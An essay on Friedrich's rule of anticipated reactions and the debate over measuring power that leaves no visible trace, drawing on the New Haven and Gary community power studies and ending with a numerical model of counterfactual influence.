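# The Rule of Anticipated Reactions: Power Exercised Without Observable Action

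## What Friedrich claimed

The rule of anticipated reactions is a proposition in political science that people often adjust their conduct to how they expect someone else to react. If they predict the reaction well, the other party never has to act, so its influence leaves little visible trace. Carl Joachim Friedrich, a German scholar who had settled at Harvard, set out the rule in the opening chapter of *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), a long study of modern government. Later writers also call it the law of anticipated reactions, with a changed meaning. The rule matters to anyone who wants to find out who holds power, because students of politics work largely from what people visibly did, and a party whose wishes others meet in advance may have done nothing at all.

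### The Foreign Office and its public

Friedrich took his main example from a private conversation in which someone asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a permanent official of the British Foreign Office, how much English public opinion influenced foreign affairs. Crowe replied that it had forced the Foreign Office to change its policy only once, in an undated quarrel over Venezuela. His answer implied that the public had very little influence. Friedrich accepted the count but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that Crowe had forgotten that policymakers considered almost every day how the public and Parliament would react to their moves. Because they judged these reactions correctly, the Foreign Office stayed out of trouble and did not have to reverse its policy.

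This is thin evidence about the Foreign Office. It consists of one private remark and Friedrich's own assertion about what officials discussed from day to day; minutes or memoranda of those discussions would make a stronger case. The example does establish a point of logic, though. Officials would rarely have to reverse themselves if the public was weak enough to ignore safely, or if it was formidable and they studied it carefully, so Crowe's tally fits both cases.

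The second, graver case is the Foreign Office's hesitation in 1914 to make clear what Britain would do if war broke out in Europe. Raymond Poincaré, the French president, was among those who later considered this hesitation a major cause of the war. Friedrich attributed it to Foreign Secretary Sir Edward Grey's fear of the Liberal public. Grey believed that the Cabinet would have to resign if it announced it was ready to fight Germany on the side of France and Russia. Crowe bitterly opposed the policy. According to Friedrich, considered opinion by 1937 held that the hesitation was a serious error, as Crowe thought, but also that Grey was right that the Cabinet would have fallen. Friedrich asked rhetorically whether this was not influence "of the most fatal sort".

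In the Venezuela case, the public had made its views known. In 1914 the Liberal public influenced Grey without having to do anything, and there was no decision to undo, only an announcement that he never made. People can also have this influence without wanting its result. Liberal voters who disliked the idea of a continental war were hardly trying to bring one about.

The case also rests on two counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened had some condition been different. The first is that the Cabinet would have fallen if Grey had made the announcement. The second is that Grey would have made it if he had not feared the reaction. The argument for influence depends more on the second claim, because Grey's fear still held him back even if he was wrong about the Cabinet. If he would have kept quiet anyway, the public's expected reaction does not explain his silence.

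### A, B and the decision record

Political scientists commonly label the parties in a power relationship A and B. Under the rule of anticipated reactions, B anticipates A's reaction and adjusts to it. In both of Friedrich's British cases, A is Parliament and the public, and B is the Foreign Office or its minister. B holds the office, commands the staff and makes the decision.

The decision record is the visible evidence of who proposed, opposed, vetoed or reversed what. Crowe counted one change of policy from such a record. A reversal is an entry in which A makes B undo a decision.

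Friedrich used "influence" to mean a form of power that is hard to observe. Most influence, he wrote, "operates by changing the conduct of people without any outward appearance of change." He compared Parliament's effect on the government to a courtesan's effect on a king, since neither leaves anything an outsider could readily point to. Such a relation may involve heavy constraint, but an outsider sees consent, and the king appears to do as he pleases.

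### The rule as an inference

Friedrich's wording of the rule is more specific than that of most later versions. He held that if a political context contains "one or more instances in which a previous decision or action is reversed," it "is likely to be permeated by the influence" of the person or group to whom an observer can trace the reversal.

Friedrich reasons from a rare, visible event to a constant influence that can't be seen. An observer sees B reverse a decision and traces the reversal to A. This shows that A was able and willing, at least once, to make B retreat. B knows this too and, because retreats are damaging and embarrassing, will think about A before making the next decision and will probably choose something A can accept. B then makes many decisions without having to reverse them, and an observer who remembers the first reversal has reason to suspect A's influence in all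 of them.

That is a cautious rule of inference. Friedrich claimed a likelihood but did not estimate it. The absence of reversals in a context shows nothing about A's influence, because A may be irrelevant there or B may predict A's reactions without error. The number of reversals is also a poor guide to the amount of influence, because a reversal usually means that B misjudged A. For example, a newly appointed minister may misjudge Parliament more often than an experienced one does.

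The rule's wording does not specify how far a "context" extends. The public had once forced a change of policy over Venezuela, but it is unclear whether this makes its influence likely in a decision about a war with Germany or only in decisions about Latin America. The inference that B influenced other decisions is only as good as their resemblance to the one B reversed. In the British examples, the decisions are alike mainly because the same officials answered to the same Parliament.

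Friedrich called the rule a hypothesis, a term he had explained at the start of the chapter. He defined a scientific law as a general description of observed events that scholars must alter when a verified observation contradicts it. He thought that political science takes most of its hypotheses from common sense and should test them against recorded history. To test this one, a historian would need a setting in which A had once forced B to retreat, and would then have to find out whether B's other decisions would have been the same without A. The second step is harder, and the passage that states the rule gives no procedure for it.

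### Officials who expect a committee

Friedrich said the rule's importance would become clear in his discussion of parliamentary government, where he applied it to committees that supervise the administration. He wrote that the mere existence of such a committee puts officials on their guard, and that they "readily anticipate the reaction" of its members. Ministers can also use a committee's reaction to predict how the rest of Parliament will react, which is why Aristide Briand resigned in 1922 and Louis Loucheur in 1925 after hostile receptions in French parliamentary committees. In the United States, where the cabinet does not depend on the confidence of Congress, the threat of a congressional investigation has some of the same effects.

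This is a rather comforting picture of bureaucracy, in which officials heed the public's representatives without waiting for an order, and Friedrich was not neutral about it. *Carl Friedrich and the Cancellation of Pareto* (Turner, 2023), a critical study, portrays him as a lifelong believer in professional administrators and a defender of the governing group to which he belonged. Friedrich had once predicted that Germany would remain a constitutional democracy with the civil service as its backbone, and he admitted in the preface of 1937 that the Nazis had made him look like a fool. Turner's criticism gives some reason to be cautious about Friedrich's confidence in attentive officials. It weakens the rule itself less, because the rule's most important illustration is a case in which, in Friedrich's own view, attentiveness to the public contributed to a catastrophe.

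His chapter on Parliament also describes an episode that doesn't fit this comforting picture well. In the nineteenth century, the Liberal leader William Gladstone campaigned among voters over the atrocities in Bulgaria. The Foreign Office was shocked and learned to keep its secrets from Parliament. Friedrich wrote that before 1914, Grey feared Parliament's reaction and so pursued a more secret policy than Britain had in a century.

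The same fear kept Grey from making a commitment in public, as the Liberal public would have wanted, but also led him to conceal what he was doing, which they would not have wanted. If B expects an unwelcome reaction from A, B can give up its plan or hide it. A has changed B's conduct either way, but comes closer to getting its way only if B gives up the plan.

### From inference to law

Many later writers state the idea as a law. If A is more powerful than B, B will comply with A's preferences even if A does nothing, because B's expectation that A will use its power has the same effect on B as its use would. In some versions, the rate at which B complies depends on what B expects A to do.

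An investigator using Friedrich's rule observes a reversal and infers that A probably has influence. To use the law, the investigator must first rank the parties by power, and can then predict what the weaker will do. The law is therefore of little help in finding out which party is more powerful, which is usually the investigator's aim. The rule and the law also fail under different conditions. Grey's secrecy is an exception to the law, because he feared Parliament but did not comply with it. The rule's inference still holds in his case, because Parliament's expected reaction plainly shaped what he did.

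Ranking the parties by power also causes trouble, because in all of Friedrich's examples of influence the party that complies is the one that holds office. The Foreign Office defers to newspaper readers, and a king to his mistress. One can defend the law by saying that Parliament was more powerful in the relevant respect, since it could bring the Cabinet down. But then "more powerful" means little more than "able to do something the other party would rather avoid," and the claim that the weak comply in advance means only that people try to avoid what they fear.

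In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) used the rule in a way closer to its original sense, as a warning about how to read a record of decisions. Suppose that an American president submits to Congress only those bills that a majority is likely to accept, and Congress passes every one. This unbroken success does not show that he has power over Congress, because it can come from his own deference in choosing what to submit. (Bachrach and Baratz call the president A because he makes the demands. In the terms given above, he is B because he does the adjusting, and Congress is A.)

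In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz added a "rule of misanticipated reactions." A person grudgingly does what he thinks another wants, then finds out that he misread the other's wishes, or that the other never meant to punish him for doing otherwise. A minister who overestimates Parliament's opposition gives up a policy it would have let pass, and nobody outside his office learns of it, whereas one who underestimates it provokes Parliament and has to retreat publicly. Grey would have made the first mistake if the Cabinet could have survived the announcement, so Friedrich's remark that considered opinion expected it to fall matters more than its brevity suggests.

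### Power as a relation between people

The rule was the third of three hypotheses that Friedrich drew from a short list of axioms about power. He declined to define power and thought no adequate scientific definition was available. Thomas Hobbes had called it the present means to secure some future apparent good, but that definition would count a dime as power. Friedrich's first axiom was that power presupposes at least two people, ordinarily a group, with objectives in common. A house, a love affair or an idea gives power only to someone who can find others who value it enough to obey him in return. The second axiom was that power is a kind of human relationship. Friedrich contrasted Hobbes, who wrote of power as a substance that some people have, with John Locke, whose philosophical writings located it in the relation itself. He judged neither view sufficient to cover all the facts.

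According to the third axiom, every power situation contains both constraint and consent, in greatly varying proportions. A situation can be high in both. Friedrich's first hypothesis gives the intensity of a political situation as √(*k*² + *c*²), where *k* is the amount of constraint and *c* the amount of consent. He conceded that nobody could yet quantify either, and proposed outward signs instead. Frequent killings and large confiscations would indicate constraint, while voluntary donations and displays of public enthusiasm would indicate consent. His second hypothesis was that power tends to concentrate in divided communities.

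Anticipation combines the two ingredients, but none of those outward signs would reveal it. Grey made his own choice because he feared what would follow from the alternative. There were no killings or confiscations for a historian to count.

Friedrich kept the mixture in *Constitutional Government and Democracy*, a later reworking of the book, where leader and led pursue common objectives "partly by consent, partly by constraint." He added that the relational view suits the long run because it allows for time. The passage does not use the rule of anticipated reactions. In 1937 he had covered influence and the rule in about a page and a half, but in 1963 *Man and His Government* gave them their own seventeen-page chapter, separate from the chapters on power and on rulership.

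Bachrach and Baratz also took power to be a relation, and they applied the word only to power over others, not power over matter. But they defined it more narrowly than Friedrich did. In their account, A has power over B only if the two are in conflict and B complies for fear that A will take away something B values more than what B gives up. The threat of such a sanction distinguishes power from influence, which Friedrich counted as a form of power. They also required that A communicate clearly what it expects of B. Grey's case meets the condition about fear, since he expected to lose office, but fits the one about communication less clearly, since he acted on a demand that Parliament had not yet made.

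They illustrated the definition with an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt, and the man obeys. If he obeys because he fears the gun, the sentry has power over him. But he may be a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed one. An onlooker would see the same order and the same obedience in either case, and to tell the cases apart would have to know what the man would have done without the gun.

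## Why records of decisions miss it

A record of a city's decisions can miss power that works through anticipated reactions, and political scientists argued at length over this difficulty in the 1960s. The dispute grew out of a study of Atlanta that the sociologist Floyd Hunter published in 1953. Hunter asked people who they thought was powerful, and concluded from their answers that a small business elite controlled the city. The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that a reputation for power is not the same as power. Business leaders may, for example, disagree about a redevelopment scheme or be too busy to form a view of it. Polsby and his allies wanted to know who had prevailed in particular decisions. They became known as pluralists because they usually found that different people prevailed on different matters.

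### Counting initiatives and vetoes

The pluralists' leading study was Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), about New Haven, Connecticut. Wealth in the city was very unequal. In 1957 its fifty largest property owners, most of them corporations, held nearly a third of the assessed value of all real property. Dahl asked whether the wealthy also governed. He examined decisions in three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' nominations for office. As a rough test of direct influence, he credited people who carried an important policy against opposition, vetoed someone else's policy, or initiated a policy nobody opposed.

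By this test, only a few people had much direct influence, and they were not the same people in each area. Dahl rejected the idea that the city's leading businessmen, whom he called Economic Notables, secretly ran New Haven. He had interviewed fifty prominent citizens who had taken part in various decisions, and none hinted at such a group.

The method has real strengths. A second investigator can go back to the same decisions and check the count, and anyone who claims that a group is powerful has to say what it got its way about. Its weakness is in the credit for unopposed initiatives. If B proposes only what A will accept, B gets credit for every proposal and A gets none, however carefully B studied A's wishes. (Dahl had noticed a related problem in 1957, when he described a "chameleon" who votes as he expects the majority to vote and so looks powerful in a count of votes.)

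Dahl took anticipation into account in New Haven. He wrote that most citizens had a moderate amount of indirect influence because elected leaders constantly kept constituents' "real or imagined preferences" in mind. Leaders also had a great deal of indirect influence on one another, since each was guided partly by what he thought the others would accept. Raymond Wolfinger gave some direct evidence of anticipation in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), where he reported personally observing the mayor's constant concern with his next election. This is better evidence than Friedrich had for the Foreign Office.

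Dahl could not count indirect influence the way he counted initiatives and vetoes. He drew diagrams of how direct and indirect influence might be distributed, but conceded that nobody could measure influence as precisely as the diagrams implied. He also pointed out that leaders shape the preferences they respond to, and thought it was probably impossible at the time to determine from direct evidence how much each shaped the other.

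### The Citizens Action Commission

The dispute came to centre on the Citizens Action Commission, which Mayor Richard Lee had set up to win acceptance for his redevelopment of the city centre. Its members were prominent citizens, including leading businessmen. The commission neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's, so on Dahl's test it had almost no direct influence. But in a passage that City Ethics' *Winter Reading* quotes, Dahl wrote that its regular endorsements made the programme appear nonpartisan and took nearly all the force out of partisan attacks.

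Dahl also remarked that Lee was particularly good at judging in advance which proposals the commission would support or reject. Bachrach and Baratz cited this remark in a footnote to *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the article that opened their criticism of the pluralists. They argued that Dahl had taken the absence of vetoes as sufficient evidence that the commission was virtually powerless, when it was just as plausible that the commission was so powerful that Lee "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with." In the next footnote, they added that A's power is not obviously smaller because B holds back proposals that A would dislike.

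Crowe's tally raised the same problem; here Lee is B and the commission is A. Friedrich's rule does not help, because it starts from a reversal and the commission had never made Lee undo anything. Dahl's own account gives the stronger reading some support. The commission's endorsement was valuable to Lee because it could blunt partisan attacks, and the commission could have withheld it, so he had good reason to find out in advance what its members would accept. But having a motive to defer does not show that he did. To show that, an investigator would need to find projects that Lee wanted but dropped because of the commission, and Bachrach and Baratz did not name any.

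Wolfinger replied that the commission's failure to object was only one piece of the evidence that business did not dominate urban renewal. He described how Lee's administration had converted and co-opted businessmen, and noted that by the early 1960s the commission had a somewhat tarnished reputation as the mayor's creature. He also reported that, on one measure of the programme's size, New Haven scored $790.25 per head in 1966, nearly fifteen times the mean of $53.51 for all cities. Such projects were not easy to start, and at the end of 1963, 29 per cent of cities with 100,000 to 250,000 people had none under way.

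These figures make it hard to picture Lee as a timid mayor whom businessmen kept from doing much. They show less about which kinds of projects he could propose. A commission might welcome any amount of downtown rebuilding and still oppose another kind of project, which Lee would then have had no reason to propose.

The commission's members may also have liked the programme. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, who restudied New Haven, argued that business leaders had themselves shaped and pressed for urban renewal. He described the local chamber of commerce as a "transmission belt" for the policies of the biggest businesspeople. If he is right, Lee may have had little need to make concessions to please the commission. It would have had no reason to veto his proposals whether it was weak, feared or already satisfied.

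The count also depends on which decisions the investigator chooses to study. According to Dahl, the Economic Notables mainly wanted to prevent tax increases, and usually relied on the mayor and the city's Board of Finance to do so. Mayors appointed businessmen to the board because this gave other businessmen confidence in the city's finances. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that Dahl discussed changes in tax rates in general terms but examined none of the board's actual decisions. The appointments look like anticipated reactions. A tax increase that no mayor dared to propose would also not appear in a record of decisions about redevelopment, schools or nominations.

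### Nondecisions

In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz argued that power has two faces and that the pluralists saw only the first, in which A openly takes part in a decision that harms B. In the second, A supports values and rules of procedure that keep an issue from coming up for decision. Their example is a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing when the time comes. He may be afraid of seeming disloyal to the institution, expect to be in a minority of one, or think that the institution's procedures would bury his proposal anyway. The minutes would not record his complaint.

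A year later, Bachrach and Baratz adopted a definition of power that requires B to fear a serious loss. A professor who keeps quiet for fear of being branded disloyal might meet that requirement, but one who merely thinks he would waste his time does not. Both anticipate a reaction, so evidence that someone kept quiet because of what he expected does not by itself show power in their sense.

Bachrach and Baratz developed the idea in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. A nondecision occurs when prevailing values, accepted rules, power relations or instruments of force prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. They distinguished this from deciding not to act, because an issue has to come up before anyone can decide to leave it alone. They used the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase "mobilization of bias" to describe the values and procedures that favour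 some issues over others.

Bachrach and Baratz took their main illustration from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small rural community they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves. They knew that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally decided everything unanimously, and that few of its leaders came from the professions. They expected those leaders to use power, influence or authority against them, as the leaders often did. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that the administrators had decided to keep quiet, but nobody else had decided anything about their grievances.

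The article mentions Friedrich's rule only in its earlier discussion of how to define power, not in the part on nondecisions. The rule still describes the administrators' conduct well, but it does not describe every nondecision. A committee may use its procedures to block a demand that people have made openly, in which case B has not held anything back. Or people may accept the prevailing values so fully that they never feel aggrieved. Anticipation is easier to investigate than these other cases because it requires someone who wants a change and expects trouble if he asks for it. That person knows about the abandoned demand and may have told a colleague or written it down.

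Geoffrey Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, criticised Bachrach and Baratz for failing to distinguish nondecisions that result from covert control from those that result from a more general mobilization of bias. The criticism is fair, and it matters for evidence as well as terminology. A town's rural values may explain why nobody raises a question about the schools, but they do not by themselves show that anyone feared the town's leaders.

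### Can anything count against it?

The pluralists' most serious objection was that no evidence could refute a claim about this kind of power. Richard Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, called Bachrach and Baratz "neo-elitists" and appealed to Karl Popper's principle that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Suppose an investigator believes a business elite runs a town. If the elite wins a public fight, the investigator can cite the win as evidence of its power. If there are no fights, the investigator can say that its opponents were too frightened to start one. If the elite loses, the investigator can say that the issue was a safe one that did not threaten its power. Since the investigator can fit any record to the theory, no record supports it.

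Polsby also argued that for everything that happens in a town, an unlimited number of other things do not happen, mostly for reasons unrelated to power. An investigator who studies some of these has to explain why they matter, and may choose the reforms he would have liked. The pluralists preferred to start with what residents were trying to achieve. In a passage that Debnam quotes, Polsby claimed only that the New Haven method had "a reasonable chance" of capturing goals that people explicitly pursued.

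Wolfinger illustrated this difficulty with *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz's book based on research in Baltimore. The book redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger remarked that by this definition a decision-maker makes a nondecision every time he wins. The Baltimore examples included both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. The book even counted the main business association's warm support for racial integration, on the ground that it deepened the division between middle-class and militant Black residents and so weakened the militants. Seemingly, almost anything the association did could have qualified.

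Bachrach and Baratz had also warned that questioning the people involved would be of little use, because they might be unaware of what was happening or want to conceal it. This advice is reasonable where people have something to hide, but it removes one of the few ways of checking the theory. An investigator can count it as evidence if informants say they were afraid, and put it down to ignorance or concealment if they deny it.

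Silence is also common among people nobody would consider dominated. Wolfinger cited a study of Seattle by the sociologist Delbert Miller, who had used Hunter's method to identify a power structure of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have limited compulsory union membership, but they were afraid to say so in public, and the law was defeated. In Springdale, the village board sometimes gave way to residents who had organised support for a measure, because its members feared that a rival slate of candidates would run against them. As in Friedrich's examples, the officeholders anticipated the reaction of people below them. An investigator who looks for anticipation only among the weak will miss such cases.

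Debnam concluded that the concept of a nondecision was unnecessary. He granted that an investigator may ask why a community did not do something, and that its inaction bears on power if someone intended it. But he held that the ordinary analysis of decisions could handle any such case.

Bachrach and Baratz conceded in 1963 that nobody can see a nondecision, but argued that an investigator can see the grievance and the values and procedures that keep it from becoming an issue. When critics complained that this meant reading minds, the two replied that courts routinely infer intentions from conduct. In *Power and Poverty* they also accepted that an investigator who can find no grievance, open or hidden, cannot claim a nondecision and must presume that people agree with the existing arrangements.

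This last concession matters most because in it they state what evidence would count against them, but they did not hold to it firmly. In their reply to Debnam, *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), they suspected that their idea of people's interests was still too narrow for cases with no apparent dissent. If people can have interests they do not recognise, then contentment is no longer evidence against the theory, and the pluralists' objection regains its force. They also accused Debnam of contradicting himself by holding both that analysts of decisions could observe these acts and that the acts were nonevents, which nobody could observe.

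Merelman's own suggestion was closer to Friedrich. He proposed using past and present demonstrations of power to judge what people now anticipate, and he thought these were the least fallible guide. This would work in Springdale, where the leaders often did act against people like the school administrators, but not for an A whom nobody has tested. *Two Faces of Power* raises the possibility of such a group, which dominates without being aware of it because nobody has ever seriously challenged its position.

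The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore sound against anyone who treats silence as proof. It is weaker against a specific claim, such as that Lee would have proposed a certain housing project if he had not expected the commission to oppose it. That claim would be false if he had never wanted the project, or had dropped it because there was no money. Drafts, letters and his staff's recollections could help test it. Dahl's critics were right that the absence of vetoes did not show that the commission was weak, but they needed evidence of this kind to show that it was powerful, and they did not supply it for New Haven.

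### A quarrel about measurement

David Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that the dispute was mainly about research methods, and that later textbooks misrepresent it when they describe it, as they often do, as a defeat for Dahl's "one-dimensional" idea of power. Dahl had defined power abstractly in a 1957 article. Roughly, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Bachrach and Baratz did not cite that article. They attacked one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, the count of successful initiatives and vetoes, and ignored the other five.

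Baldwin's distinction shows where the error lies. Dahl's definition depends on what B would otherwise have done, which in New Haven means what Lee would have proposed if he had not had to consider the commission. A count of vetoes does not show this. One can therefore accept Dahl's definition without inferring that the commission was weak because it was silent.

The definition is still open to some criticism, though. Baldwin himself reports that Dahl changed it in 1976 to say that A's preferences lead to a change in B's behaviour. Dahl made the change in response to a book by his former student Jack Nagel, and thought its main advantage was that it made Friedrich's rule easier to take into account.

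### Gary and East Chicago

The most ambitious attempt to meet the pluralists' objection was Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson wanted to explain why some cities with dirty air did nothing about it. He began with two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that had similar populations and levels of air pollution. East Chicago adopted an air pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

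The comparison is an answer to Polsby's question about which nonevents deserve study. Gary failed to do countless other things between 1949 and 1962. But a similar city next door had passed an ordinance of this kind, so there was some reason to expect one in Gary and to look for whatever had delayed it.

Crenson's explanation was that a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary. It had built the town, and the town's prosperity depended on it, whereas East Chicago had several steel firms. He did not find that the company had fought controls. Its executives listened to campaigners and agreed that the pollution was terrible, but would not commit themselves either way. One campaigner later said he would have preferred an open fight, because something might then have come of it. Crenson thought the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from emerging for many years. When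 people in Gary finally drafted an ordinance, they took account of what they thought the company would accept.

Two cities are too few to support this explanation. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance. Crenson argued that such organisations have little interest in clean air, because it benefits everyone and gives them no favours to hand out. Either difference might account for the delay. He therefore studied a sample of 51 cities, using interviews with local leaders, and found that air pollution tended to be a less prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power.

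This result could have contradicted Crenson's theory, so the theory was open to refutation in a way that the claims about Baltimore were not. Bachrach and Baratz called his book first-rate. Even Debnam admired its ingenious comparisons and its criticism of the pluralists' loose notion of indirect influence.

Polsby's objection to Hunter's use of reputations has less force against Crenson's. Hunter took a reputation for power as evidence that its holders controlled the city, whereas Crenson proposed that the reputation itself deterred people from raising an issue, which it can do even if it is undeserved. But Crenson's informants were not necessarily the people who might have campaigned for clean air. To show that the reputation caused the silence, one would want to know what those potential campaigners believed.

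Debnam objected to the larger sample for a different reason. He thought it reduced the cities to "little more than statistical artifacts" and so lost sight of the communities whose power relations were in dispute. The statistics cannot show whether anyone in a given city considered raising the issue and decided against it. The history of Gary comes closer to showing this, but it covers only one city. Crenson also lacked a design in which A's ability to react changes while other conditions stay much the same. Later researchers used such designs to isolate anticipation.

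Public silence may also follow a private threat. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) describes Carl Weigand, an official who was trying to control industrial air pollution in the same part of Indiana. He said in 1969 that sometimes a company had only to call a councilman or city hall and mention that it could move its operation, and the authorities would not enforce their pollution policies. If nobody records such a call, a researcher may mistake an explicit threat for a case of anticipated reactions. Weigand was not talking about U.S. Steel, and his remark concerns enforcement, so it does not refute Crenson's account of Gary.

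People in Gary may also have kept quiet because they thought clean air would cost too much. The social theorist Steven Lukes used Crenson's study in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) to argue that power can work against people's interests even when they voice no complaint. Baldwin objects that Lukes repeatedly assumed, in parentheses, that pollution control would not cause unemployment. Steelworkers had an interest in keeping their jobs as well as in breathing clean air. If controls would have made steel more expensive to produce and so reduced employment, some workers might have opposed them without fearing retaliation from the company. The same dependence on steel could also explain why local leaders considered the industry powerful. The correlation across the 51 cities might then appear even if nobody had held back a demand for fear of how a company would react.

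## A worked model in which power leaves no trace

The disputes over New Haven and Gary depended on what people would have done if they had not expected a reaction. This can be calculated in a small numerical model, because both parties' preferences and options are known. B makes a decision, and A can then undo it. B could be a minister who decides the size of a programme, and A the parliament he answers to.

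Policy is a number between 0 and 10. B wants 9 and chooses first. A wants 3, sees B's choice, and either lets it stand or overturns it. If A overturns it, policy becomes 3, A loses 2 for the time and trouble, and B loses 2 for the embarrassment. In either case, each side also loses the distance between the final policy and the one it wants. If A lets a choice of 7 stand, for example, A loses 4 and B loses 2. When A would lose equally either way, it lets the choice stand. Both sides know all of this.

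### What B chooses

We solve the model backward, starting with A's decision. If A overturns B's choice, it gets its ideal policy of 3 but loses 2 points, so it tolerates any policy from 1 to 5 and overturns the rest. If B chooses 9, A overturns it and B loses 8, which is 6 for the distance between 9 and 3 plus 2 for the embarrassment. If B chooses 5, A lets it stand and B loses only 4. A would overturn anything higher, and anything lower is further from what B wants, so B chooses 5 and A does nothing.

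B would give way even without the embarrassment, because B would then lose 6 by choosing 9, which is still more than 4. The embarrassment matters only when B is unsure what A wants.

The decision record shows only that B chose 5 and nobody objected. It would be the same if B had wanted 5 all along and A had no right to overturn anything. Repeating the decision a hundred times would not distinguish the two cases, because both would produce a hundred choices of 5. The record is therefore consistent both with A having moved policy by 4 points and with A having had no effect. This is the ambiguity in Crowe's tally, and it arises here even though the record is complete.

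### Three counterfactuals

To find out what difference A made, an investigator has to compare what happened with something that did not happen. The model allows several such comparisons, and they give different answers.

The action counterfactual is what would have happened if A had acted differently and B had made the same choice. If A had overturned B's choice of 5, policy would have moved from 5 to 3. That 2-point change measures what A could still do after B had chosen, but it leaves out the 4 points B had already given up by choosing 5 instead of 9.

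The capacity counterfactual is what would have happened if A had lacked the means to react and B had known this before choosing. B would then have chosen 9. This comparison recovers the missing 4 points because it lets B choose again, whereas the action counterfactual holds B's choice fixed.

The two comparisons move in opposite directions as the cost of overturning changes. A lower cost makes A stronger, because A will then object to smaller departures from 3. The table shows the effect of changing this cost while everything else stays the same.

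| Cost to A of overturning | B's choice | Change in policy if A overturned that choice | Change in policy if A had no right to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

When A can overturn choices at no cost, B gives A exactly what it wants, and A has nothing left to change. When overturning costs 6, B ignores A altogether, and A could move policy substantially if it were willing to bear that cost. An investigator who looked only at what A could change by acting now would therefore rank the power of these five As in the wrong order.

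The preference counterfactual is what would have happened if A had wanted something else and B had known this before choosing. Suppose A wanted policy at 6 and would set it there if A overturned B's choice. A would tolerate anything from 4 to 8, and B would choose 8. A 3-point change in what A wants moves policy by 3 points, although A does nothing in either case.

This comparison can reveal power that the capacity counterfactual misses. Suppose A wants 9, as B does. B chooses 9, and would choose 9 if A had no rights at all, so the capacity counterfactual shows no effect. But if A had wanted 3, B would have chosen 5. Domhoff's picture of New Haven resembles this case, because he thought business leaders already favoured the mayor's programme. Removing their means of opposing it might have changed nothing, even if the mayor would have had to respect their wishes if they had wanted something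 else.

### Dahl's measure

Dahl's 1957 article *The Concept of Power* defined power and proposed a way to measure it. The amount of A's power over B is the probability that B does something if A performs a certain act, minus the probability that B does it if A does not. Dahl gave the example of a president who appeals on television for higher taxes. If the Senate is 40 per cent likely to raise taxes after an appeal and 10 per cent likely without one, the president's power in this respect is 0.3.

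To apply this measure to the model, an investigator needs some cases in which A acts and some in which it does not. B's response here is choosing 5 or less, which B does every time in the record. A never acts, so the probability of that response without an act is 1. The investigator has no cases from which to estimate the probability with an act, and so cannot calculate the difference. Even a guessed probability could not exceed 1, so the difference would be zero or negative, and the measure could not show that A has any power over B.

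A neither reverses B's choice nor threatens to, so it doesn't matter which of these counts as the act. A reversal would also fail another of Dahl's conditions, that A's act come before B's response, because A can overturn only what B has already chosen.

Dahl knew that the necessary data might be missing. He and two colleagues had tried to rank 34 American senators by influence. They found no systematic record of what senators did before a vote, so they used the votes instead. But votes do not show when a senator made no attempt to influence the others, so they compared what the Senate did when he voted for a measure with what it did when he voted against it. This comparison also fails in the model, because A takes no visible position.

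The article ends with an imaginary dialogue in which a critic proposes giving up the concept of power because investigators can so rarely make the observations it requires. The defender answers that the definition still provides a standard, so researchers who use a poor substitute at least know what is wrong with it. This is a good answer if the data are missing by chance, but in the model they are missing because A's right to overturn is so effective. The investigator will therefore lack them in exactly the cases where A has the most influence over a well-informed B.

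The measure can still work if it compares cases by whether A has the right to overturn B's choice, instead of by whether A acts. B is certain to choose 5 or less if A has the right and never does so if A lacks it, so the difference in probability is 1, the highest possible value. This is the capacity counterfactual again, expressed as a probability. To estimate the difference, an investigator would need to observe Bs who face an A without the right.

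### When B misjudges A

So far B has known exactly what A wants. Suppose instead that B believes A wants 6, when A wants 3. B chooses 8, expecting A to tolerate it. A overturns it, policy becomes 3, and B loses 8, when it would have lost 4 with a correct forecast. The record now contains a reversal, though A's wishes and rights are the same as before.

If B makes the opposite mistake and believes that A wants 1, B chooses 3. This concession is needless, and A does not reverse it.

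B may also be uncertain about A rather than mistaken. Suppose that some As want 3 and the rest want 6, and B knows the proportions but not which kind it faces. B can choose 5, which both kinds accept, and lose 4 for certain. Or it can gamble on 8, losing 1 if A wants 6 and 8 if A wants 3. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of facing an A that wants 3 is less than 3 in 7, or about 43 per cent.

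| Share of As that want 3 | B's choice | Share of choices overturned | Average final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0% | 8 |
| 20% | 8 | 20% | 7 |
| 40% | 8 | 40% | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| 100% | 5 | 0% | 5 |

Without A, policy would be 9 in every row. When the share of strict As rises, reversals at first become more common and A's effect on policy grows. Once strict As are common enough, B stops gambling, so reversals disappear, and A's effect is at its largest.

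Embarrassment now makes B more cautious. If a reversal carried no extra penalty for B, B would gamble whenever the chance of a strict A was below 60 per cent. With an extra penalty of 10, B would gamble only below 20 per cent. Reversals are therefore rare because officials who know what A will accept have no need to risk one, and those who are unsure often find it safer to concede too much.

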